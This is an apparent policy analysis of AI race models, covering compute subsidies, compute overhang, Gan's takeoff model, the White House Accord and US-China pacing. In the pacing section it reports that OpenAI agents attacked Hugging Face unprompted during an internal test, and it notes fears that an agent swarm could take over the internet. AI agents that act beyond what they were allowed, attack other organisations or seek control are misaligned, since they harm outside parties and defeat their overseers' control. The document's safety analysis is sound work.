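### A moderate subsidy for the leader or the follower

With a smaller budget, it matters who gets the money. The next table gives the model's solutions, again with α and β at 0.5, independent risks and d at zero, but now the leader gets twice as much performance as the follower from the same compute. A subsidy halves the price the recipient pays for compute. Each row uses a different value of A to keep the starting risks similar, so figures can be compared only within a row.

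| Chance that nobody causes a disaster | No subsidy | Leader only | Follower only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off (θ = 0) | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| Moderate (θ = 1) | 82.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | 84.8% | 84.5% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

If a government can help only one developer, it should help the follower in the first row, the leader in the second, and neither in the third. Jensen and colleagues also double one developer's productivity, and their graphs show much the same shift as θ rises.

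When there is no trade-off between performance and safety, the follower can use a discount on computing to improve its safety. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 88.6 to 91.5 per cent, while the leader's barely changes. A discount for the leader makes the leader safer but lowers the follower's chance to 87.8 per cent, because a follower that is less likely to win has less to lose from a disaster and so spends less on preventing one.

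When the trade-off between safety and performance is strong, a discount for the follower makes both developers more dangerous. The follower builds a more capable system that is harder to keep safe, and the leader puts more into performance to stay ahead. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90.4 to 89.4 per cent and the follower's from 93.8 to 92.8 per cent. A discount for the leader does less damage because it reduces some of the competitive pressure. But at θ = 2 even the leader gains more performance than it can make safe, so it is best to subsidise neither developer.

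The choice is simpler if only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more productive developer is then better whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless performance makes safety much easier. A follower that cuts corners does less harm in this case because it usually loses.

All these effects are small. Halving the price of compute would be an enormous subsidy in practice, yet it changes the overall risk by less than four percentage points everywhere in the table. Other inputs would give effects of different sizes, but Jensen also concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising as a way to improve safety. He thinks discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

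### Should the more careful developer get the money?

In this model, a government is often wrong to help the developer that cares most about safety. Whether it is wrong depends on what it means to care about safety.

One kind of careful developer believes A is low because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. Suppose it is right and its rival is overconfident. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is safer when the rival is wildly overconfident, but subsidising the rival can be safer when it is only somewhat overconfident. If the risks are independent, subsidising the careful developer isn't always safer, even when the rival is extremely overconfident.

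Another kind of careful developer has more to lose from a disaster, so its d is higher. In this case, subsidising the less careful developer is better over a wide range of inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the careful developer's d is twice its rival's, and helping the rival is safer at every value of θ shown. A careless developer cuts corners much more than a careful one when it falls behind, so giving it an advantage removes its main reason for recklessness. But in another example, where safety work is much more productive and performance work is less productive, subsidising the careful developer is better once θ is high enough.

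In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen writes that he isn't completely sure what drives this result. He suspects that it comes from assuming that a developer far behind keeps competing and can still cause a disaster. If such developers gave up instead, a large lead for the careful developer would look much better. He also finds that when the careful developer is the more productive one, it should get the cheaper compute for some middle values of θ.

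Another problem with subsidising careless developers as a policy is that the model assumes whoever sets the price knows how much each developer fears a disaster. Real companies could deliberately appear careless to get cheap chips.

### Paying for a trailing national developer

A government that buys compute for a lagging national company is giving a moderate subsidy to the less productive developer. In the main version of the model, this helps if the trade-off is weak and does harm if it is strong. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off is probably more likely, in which case the model implies that the subsidy would do harm.

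But the model probably exaggerates the effect in both directions. With β at 0.5, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's performance compute and equally good methods has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Doubling its compute raises that to 26 per cent. IFP estimates that the top Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the leader's compute. Mistral probably has less, and its chance of overtaking Anthropic is far below one in five. If a follower has almost no chance of winning, the leaders have little reason to speed up when it gets a few thousand more chips. Most of the public machines that governments have built are for research and for running models anyway, so they hardly affect this race.

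A subsidy that creates a new developer is different because the newcomer can have its own accidents. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. They find that a cautious public entrant can still improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, describes a government project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more careful.

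Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful that one developer's example will slow the others. In his model, when one developer adopts the slower pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. A follower's example would presumably have even less effect than a leader's. A government that mainly wants safety could pay only for safety work, an option Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study in a follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*.

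### No measured value for the trade-off

All of this advice depends on how θ compares with α/β, and there is little evidence on either. Jensen and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which language models' scores on some safety tests improved with compute along a power law, as performance does. One found that helpfulness and harmlessness scaled similarly with model size. That is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request is very little evidence about the odds of a catastrophe. The trade-off could also be weak for today's systems but strong for systems that can deceive their testers.

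Commercial pressure might help with ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI model and bear some of the costs when it goes wrong. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition between them generally increases that investment. This suggests that competition doesn't always hurt safety, but the result applies to competition between the developer's customers, not to a race between developers.

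Measuring α would be difficult even with a company's full cooperation. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. Gan also includes a use of compute that Jensen and colleagues leave out, which is serving customers. In his baseline, a developer spends 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on customers. It could double its safety compute by reducing the customer share to 40 per cent, without slowing its capability research. Dividing compute only between safety and capability research may therefore overstate how much a racing developer would have to slow down to do more safety work.

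### More developers and more than one round

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically rather than proving them. Their program starts from a guess at what each developer spends, calculates each one's best response to the others, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. They tested each claim on many combinations of inputs and kept the claims that always held. The main dividing line can be confirmed by hand for identical developers with independent risks. When θ equals α/β, a developer's odds of safety depend only on the ratio of its safety compute to its performance compute, and the price doesn't affect that ratio. The claims about unequal developers rest on the numerical tests.

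The race has a single round, so developers can't respond to each other over time, and nothing accumulates from one year to the next.

The number of developers is also fixed, which matters more for the question of price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an "access effect", in which cheaper computing lets more developers reach a given level of performance. In the first example above, halving the price at θ = 0.5 raised the chance that neither of two developers causes a disaster from 81 to about 83 per cent. If the lower price also brings in a third developer that is just as safe, the chance that none of the three causes a disaster is about 75 per cent, so cheaper compute could increase the overall risk even though it makes each developer safer.

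That calculation favours the newcomer by assuming that its entry makes nobody race harder. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm shifts resources from safety towards speed as more firms join. Gan also finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, whether extra resources help depends instead on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Above that number, a firm can expect to lose from achieving AGI, but firms race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they had dropped out. Extra resources then raise the risk. In both cases, they bring AGI sooner. On this account, subsidising compute could be reasonable for two or three developers but would be reckless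 for a dozen, even if the technology were the same.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly on people or companies. The closest test is Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, but they varied only the maximum risk of a setback, not the players' resources. A version in which players spent a budget on speed and safety, at prices the researchers could change, would be a much better test.

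## How does growing computing capacity change the time available for safety work?

The race in Jensen and colleagues' model lasts a single round, so chips can't accumulate. Real developers keep their chips for years and add more every month. Some people conclude from this that more chips now will bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Others conclude the opposite, that holding development back while chips accumulate just postpones the danger, because developers could use the whole stock (called a compute overhang) for training once the restraint ended.

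The first claim has more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that compute correlates strongly with capability, and predicts that slower compute growth will slow AI progress. Nobody has yet paused AI development for long enough to test the second claim, so it rests on analogies and models. The equations in Gan's November 2026 paper on racing suggest that accumulated chips reduce the benefit of a year's pause by about a third, but Gan assumed the inputs rather than measuring them.

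### Where the overhang argument comes from

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The early concern was about running AI systems, not training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone writes the software. The owner of the first such system could then run many copies of it almost immediately.

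Later writers applied the idea to pauses. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagines a worldwide ban on AI progress that is fully lifted after five years. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more compute than before once it ends. Heninger finds no examples of overhang in other technologies, which is mild evidence against the worry. AI could be an exception, though, because the chips that serve customers during a ban can be used to train new models as soon as it ends.

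*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the same forum, recommends that people define the term or avoid it, because it has so many meanings. Its preferred definition is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which is the useful sense for judging a pause.

An overhang also depends on continued chip purchases. Epoch AI argues that investors already hold back because returns are uncertain, and a long ban on better models would presumably make them more cautious. Customers would still want the existing models, so purchases probably wouldn't stop. But a forecast that extends today's growth through a five-year ban is likely to overstate the jump when the ban ends.

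### OpenAI's case for an early start

In 2023, OpenAI cited the compute overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. According to the OpenAI passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, another LessWrong post, many at OpenAI thought it was safest for AGI to start early and progress slowly afterwards, partly because an early start would mean "less of a compute overhang".

If the first very powerful system needed nearly all the chips its developer could get, the developer couldn't suddenly run a thousand copies or train something a thousand times bigger. Further progress would have to wait for new chips, which would give people time to respond to each step.

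OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay that the post discusses, also suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. The two ideas fit together because both depend on chips staying scarce. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later sought money for chip manufacturing. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why anyone worried about an overhang would do that. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes the same objection, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

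The objection is mostly right. OpenAI's case for an early start depended on chips being scarce when the first powerful systems appeared, so a developer that makes this case weakens it by making chips plentiful. It also increases the stock of chips that would be available at the end of any later pause. But the objection doesn't show that buying chips directly creates an overhang, because a developer that trains on new chips as soon as they arrive leaves none unused.

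The argument itself also faces objections. Another commenter pointed out that if AGI arrives very early, developers won't yet have scaled up as far as they could, leaving a large overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals they intend. If that is right, smoother progress would help little, because developers would still build dangerous systems before anyone could control them.

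### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan models takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research. This period starts when a system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those points.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever the developers do. Research compute has diminishing returns, so quadrupling it only doubles the speed of progress. Better models also speed up research, so progress is ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute.

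Meanwhile, each developer spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research and accumulates safety knowledge, S. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is state hazard, the danger of having a system of the present capability in use, and k × speed is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard builds up with every month and step hazard with every advance. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both hazards to 36 per cent of what they would otherwise have been at every later level of capability.

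In Gan's model, three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the prospects of all three. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone to maximise their joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
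|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no advantage in finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A racing developer accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize. Each developer also counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, and that multiplies whatever it gains from speed.

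These percentages aren't forecasts. Four of the main inputs (18 months, 75 per cent, three companies, and a 40 per cent risk under regulation) come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan chose the 50 per cent research share himself, then set the strength of the prize so that racing developers would choose that share. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no prize strength produces it. If the race carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8 per cent, but the reduction shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

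The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, which would leave developers with about 2,900 times as much compute by the end. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth while developers spent almost nothing on better models.

### How much time the chips take away

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff, T in months, simplifies with his inputs to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √R

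where R is the research compute at the start, relative to that of a racing developer. At R = 1 the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18. Halving the research share makes R 0.5 and the right-hand side 3.59, so the takeoff lasts 22.1 months. The developer does half as much research at first but gets only four extra months, because it reaches each later stage with more chips.

The same formula shows what happens if a developer starts with more or fewer chips and still puts half of them into research. Gan reports the risks for the baseline number of chips and for half that number, and his hazard equations give the risks for other starting amounts.

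| Compute at the start | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the baseline | 11.2 months | 87% |
| Twice | 14.4 months | 82% |
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% |
| Half | 22.1 months | 66% |
| A quarter | 26.6 months | 55% |

The risks are calculated for three developers that all start with the same amount of compute. The lengths apply to a single developer, so one with a quarter of the leader's compute would finish 8.6 months after the leader. That ignores drafting, which would probably let a real follower finish sooner.

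The table supports the claim that more chips now leave less time for safety work, and it also shows why the overhang matters. Gan sets up the model so that a 12-month pause at the start, with compute also frozen, lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He doesn't report what happens if compute keeps growing during the pause, but his equations imply that the risk would fall only to about 52 per cent. The stock of chips would quadruple in those 12 months, so the takeoff would then last 11.2 months and end only about five months later than without a pause.

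The pause still reduces risk by 23 percentage points, compared with 35 if compute had not grown. With these inputs, an overhang is a poor reason to reject a pause, though it does justify limiting chips during one. AI Futures Project worries about overhang most for long international agreements, because compute not used for capability research becomes "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. It thinks the problem matters less for a national slowdown, which would probably be shorter.

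### When delay raises the risk

Delay helps in this model only because safety research teaches people something in the meantime. If it taught them nothing, an extra month would only be another month with a dangerous system in use. Racing developers would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

Even with safety research, the timing matters. During a pause, state hazard continues at the present level of capability, while the growing knowledge reduces all the hazard still to come. If compute is frozen too, Gan's equations imply that a pause of any length lowers the risk when

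hazard still ahead > current monthly state hazard / 0.086

where 0.086 is the safety knowledge gained each month. In other words, the hazard ahead must be worth more than about 11.6 months of the current state hazard.

A racing developer gets halfway up the capability scale after about 15 months. At that point, the hazard ahead is 1.04 and the state hazard is 0.053 a month, or 0.62 over 11.6 months, so a pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Two months later, the developer is three-quarters of the way up. The hazard ahead has fallen to 0.66 and the state hazard has risen to 0.18 a month, so a pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

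That result depends heavily on what happens after the final system is built. Gan counts no danger after the takeoff period, on the assumption that the final system, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. Under that assumption, pausing just before reaching safety is a bad idea. A late pause would look much better if the final system were itself dangerous. A developer could also withdraw its strongest system during the pause, which would reduce the state hazard that makes waiting dangerous.

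AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable late in development, partly because more capable systems can help with safety research. Gan's baseline leaves this out and has safety knowledge grow at a constant rate. AI Futures Project also criticises rules that fix the share of compute used for research, because they add most of their time while systems are still fairly weak. Gan's common rule has this problem, since by his formulas about 64 of its 69 months pass before the halfway point. The more dangerous second half takes about five months, compared with three in the race.

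### More developers, or one careful one

In the model, adding developers speeds up the race. Two developers put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the model's maximum. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. The race speeds up because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the total danger as its own.

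These figures don't count the newcomer's own accidents, because they hold the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share. When Gan gives every developer the same hazard of its own, developers may slow down a little as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates. Neither version is encouraging for a government thinking of creating a new frontier developer.

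One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone:

| Research share adopted | Rivals' share if only one adopts it | Risk if only one adopts it | Risk if all adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case the single developer achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. That is still a large reduction for one company to make, and a drop from 75 to 57 per cent would be well worth having if the numbers were right.

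Full sharing of research findings would slow the race as much as the common rule would. If every developer published each capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reward for being faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, and the developer would have to take into account all the danger its own work added.

Current open-weight releases are very different from this, because a company that publishes a finished model has already had months to use the findings behind it and can keep its training methods private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without sharing their own. The result is best read as an explanation of why secrecy speeds up a race rather than as an argument for publishing more model parameters.

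### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It asks for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
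- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but didn't sign, and no Chinese or European developer has signed.

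The accord doesn't cover speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still lower the risk if audits led to more or better safety work. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The risk in the race falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, even though the developers respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share reduces the risk to 4.1 per cent.

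That response is exaggerated, because devoting 25 per cent to safety and 75 per cent to capability leaves nothing for customers. The developers in Gan's model accept this because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers during the takeoff, but real companies would be very reluctant to give up that revenue. The audits might therefore do more good than the model suggests if they change how much safety work the companies do, although nothing in the accord requires such a change.

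### Delay and people alive today

Gan's common rule serves the developers' joint interests but leaves out those of their customers and everyone else who would die in a catastrophe or might benefit from AI. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper that Gan cites among studies of these wider trade-offs, considers timing from the standpoint of people who already exist. Delay harms them in a way that Gan's model omits, because some will die waiting for medicine that a powerful AI might have provided.

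About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.06 per cent of the world's population a month. The common rule treats a month's delay as reducing the developers' payoff by 0.25 per cent. On this rough comparison, if deaths were the only harm from waiting and a catastrophe would kill everyone, Gan's hazard figures would justify at least as much delay for people alive today as for the developers. The case for delay would be weaker if safety research progressed slowly, or if people also counted the healthier and richer lives they were missing.

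### Does the extra compute go to safety research?

Gan's 5 per cent safety share is an assumption, and outsiders can't easily check the real figure. AI Futures Project suggests that companies start sharing how they divide their compute, publicly or with third parties. It proposes first running a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent. It would eventually like the US government to require companies to use about 25 per cent of their compute for safety research and 70 per cent for serving customers, leaving 5 per cent for capability research.

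A company could meet such a minimum by relabelling capability research as safety work. To discourage this, AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would then be spending its own compute on results its competitors could also use. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to frontier systems.

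If a developer keeps its safety share at 5 per cent while its compute doubles every six months, it has eight times as much safety compute after 18 months. In Gan's model this makes no difference, because learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute. These assumptions may be reasonable for work limited by people's time, such as thinking of new approaches or finding out how a system fails in use, but they are less reasonable for work that needs many large experiments.

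Whether more chips are dangerous in the model depends largely on this assumption. If safety learning sped up with total compute exactly as capability research does, developers with more chips would reach each level of capability sooner but with the same safety knowledge as before. Step hazard would be unchanged, and state hazard would have fewer months to build up. Extra compute would therefore make the takeoff safer, reversing the trend in the table of starting compute.

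## If the leaders slow down, will those behind overtake them?

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. The usual argument against slowing down is that if American developers hold back and Chinese ones don't, China will end up with the best AI. Most calculations published in late 2026 suggest that the American lead would shrink but survive, as long as the slowdown is moderate and China stays short of chips. Rivalry inside the United States may be the harder problem, because Meta reached the frontier in October and its chief executive rejects a coordinated slowdown.

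### The pacing proposals

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on pacing the frontier. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work.

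Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei warns that some of the coordination is "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

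These requests are addressed to frontier companies, so they may not cover a developer as far behind as Mistral. Chinese developers are included only in the third step, through their government. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict their access to chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation. The plan therefore relies more on holding foreign followers back than on asking them to slow down.

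In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. According to thezvi, he answers the worry about China by saying America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backs three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

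Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but they may have meant different things. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump opposed any slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

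### How long a lead lasts

Amodei accepts part of Trump's argument. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian regimes, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the slowdown exceeds it. A simple formula shows how long that would take. If the leader is L months ahead, the follower draws level after

t = L / (v − f) months

where f is the leader's new speed and v is the follower's, both as fractions of the leader's full speed. With a lead of seven months, a leader that stops completely loses it in seven months. At half speed it has 14 months, if the follower keeps going as before (v = 1).

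That last condition matters a lot. If the follower's speed drops to 0.75 because there is less to copy, it takes 28 months to catch up instead of 14. If it drops to 0.5, the follower never catches up. ChinaTalk rejects what it calls the common intuition that China would continue at about its old speed.

Some evidence supports the intuition that those behind would overtake. Mozilla estimated in September that the length of the tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, as Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla put the gap between them at 4.4 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, even without a slowdown.

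But Mozilla measured those rates while open developers could learn from closed models. Mozilla also promotes open models, and later results were less favorable to them. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's general index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A change in the index accounts for some of that gap.

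Chinese opinion on the gap has shifted about as much as the measurements of it. In January, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up, though one analyst suspected them of lobbying for permission to buy Nvidia chips. In June, Musk predicted that China would match the then-current frontier by early 2027. Zhipu's co-founder replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

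A Chinese blog post, which ChinaTalk translated as *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, points out that Chinese models with scores close to Fable 5's appeared only after Anthropic released Fable 5. Chinese developers may need a leader to follow, or they may just be slower. Nobody has observed what they do when American developers slow down, so v is a guess.

### Parrack's case that America can afford it

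In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks how it would affect American national security. Pacing here means that companies run research and development below full speed, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, while continuing to sell AI services. He concludes that America can do this without unacceptable harm to its security, because its multiyear lead in compute matters more than a few months' lead in models.

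He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The gap between individual companies is smaller, with a leading American developer having about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't divide perfectly among more machines, so he thinks this makes it only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. (That is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan assumes the same diminishing returns.)

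An American company could therefore match its rival's research speed with less than 30 per cent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Under the formula, a Chinese developer that had caught up and had nothing left to copy would progress at about 0.53 times the American company's full speed. The American company could slow to roughly that speed without falling behind, though it might well lose most of its lead in the process.

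Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow a developer much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A more careful company could plausibly have avoided some of this, but one company's bad year isn't enough evidence that careful development is generally as fast.

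A slowdown could help protect the American lead over China, but only if companies use the time to improve their security. If China can steal a leading model's parameters, it can eliminate that lead almost immediately, and thieves can keep trying while companies work on their defenses.

Parrack writes that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China could. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. This assumes that American companies' combined research compute matches China's. If three American companies each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much left.

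### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute while the US can't, export controls might fail, and the US might lose its lead by accident. His estimates allow a rough test of the first two. The table uses the square-root rule and assumes, for illustration, that the leading American company has a fifth of US compute and that China's compute would triple if export controls failed.

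| Situation | American company's compute relative to its rival's | Its research speed relative to its rival's | Slowest speed at which it isn't overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 53% of full speed |
| China pools all its compute | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 75% |
| China's compute triples | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 93% |
| Both | 0.6 times | 0.8 times | Overtaken even at full speed |

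China pooling its chips looks manageable by itself. China would have to take chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and others and stop serving their customers, and the leading American company would still be ahead if it had more than a ninth of American compute. The US government could also let American companies pool their chips, though that would create a single very powerful project and probably require changes to competition law.

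Failed export controls are a much bigger threat, because they leave the leaders almost no room to slow down. The case for pacing therefore depends on the chip restrictions that Amodei wants to keep. For now, those restrictions seem to be tightening. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the new American rental rules have left AI chips unused in Asia, where Chinese companies used to rent them. But DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which would make it less vulnerable to American rules.

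An American company that lost the lead by accident could regain it. If a Chinese developer got three months ahead at its own speed, an American company working 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. It could also learn from any models the Chinese developer published. But the factor of 1.9 applies to developers with equally capable models, and a Chinese developer that was ahead would have better AI to help with its research. If AI was doing most of the research by then, the American company might be unable to make up the three months.

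### Why the estimates run from 3.5 to 16

Other writers give different compute ratios because they compare different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, compares the total computing power on each side and gives a ratio of 10, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Parrack's ratio of 9 is based on roughly the same comparison. IFP's ratio of 16, which ChinaTalk relies on, compares the top developers in each country.

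80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also uses the figure 16 but describes it as the ratio between the countries, which is probably a loose version of IFP's estimate.

The estimates that conflict are 16 and Parrack's 3.5, since both compare developers. The choice of companies may explain some of the difference, because a giant like ByteDance has much more compute than a start-up like DeepSeek. By the square-root rule, a ratio of 16 makes American research four times as fast, so the leader could slow to a quarter of full speed without falling behind. Parrack's lower figure is therefore more cautious for his argument.

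Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion about much milder safety rules, which would make companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. It calls these "relatively cheap asks", and they would burden a company much less than giving up half of its research compute.

### Less compute, or later releases

ChinaTalk examines two ways to slow down. The first limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it, because compute has diminishing returns and a company that gives up a large share of it falls behind less than people expect.

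By IFP's conversion, a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, so each halving of American research compute would eventually shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. A nine-month lead, which includes models the Americans haven't released, would fall to just under six months after one halving and to two and a half after two. The conversion is shaky, as the earlier comparison with distillation showed, and it doesn't account for Chinese developers having less to copy as the gap narrows.

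In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. This is close to what Musk suggested. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the true gap and might widen it, since Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. The next table assumes that companies delay each release by an extra six months and that Chinese developers release their models immediately.

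| | Best American model, released or not, ahead by | Best released American model ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 9 months | 7 months |
| After it, if Chinese progress is unaffected | 9 months | 1 month |
| After it, if Chinese developers lose six months of progress | 15 months | 7 months |

The truth probably lies somewhere between the last two rows, because Chinese developers do a good deal of their own research. In the second row, China would appear almost level in the public rankings although its real position hadn't changed, and politicians might well respond by ending the delay.

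ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, since capability grows as fast as before. Delays also do little about Amodei's main worry, because they keep a model running inside the company for longer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. Delays do give defenders more time before outsiders can misuse a new capability. Companies could combine pacing with release delays, which would cost them revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

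### A lead that never feels large enough

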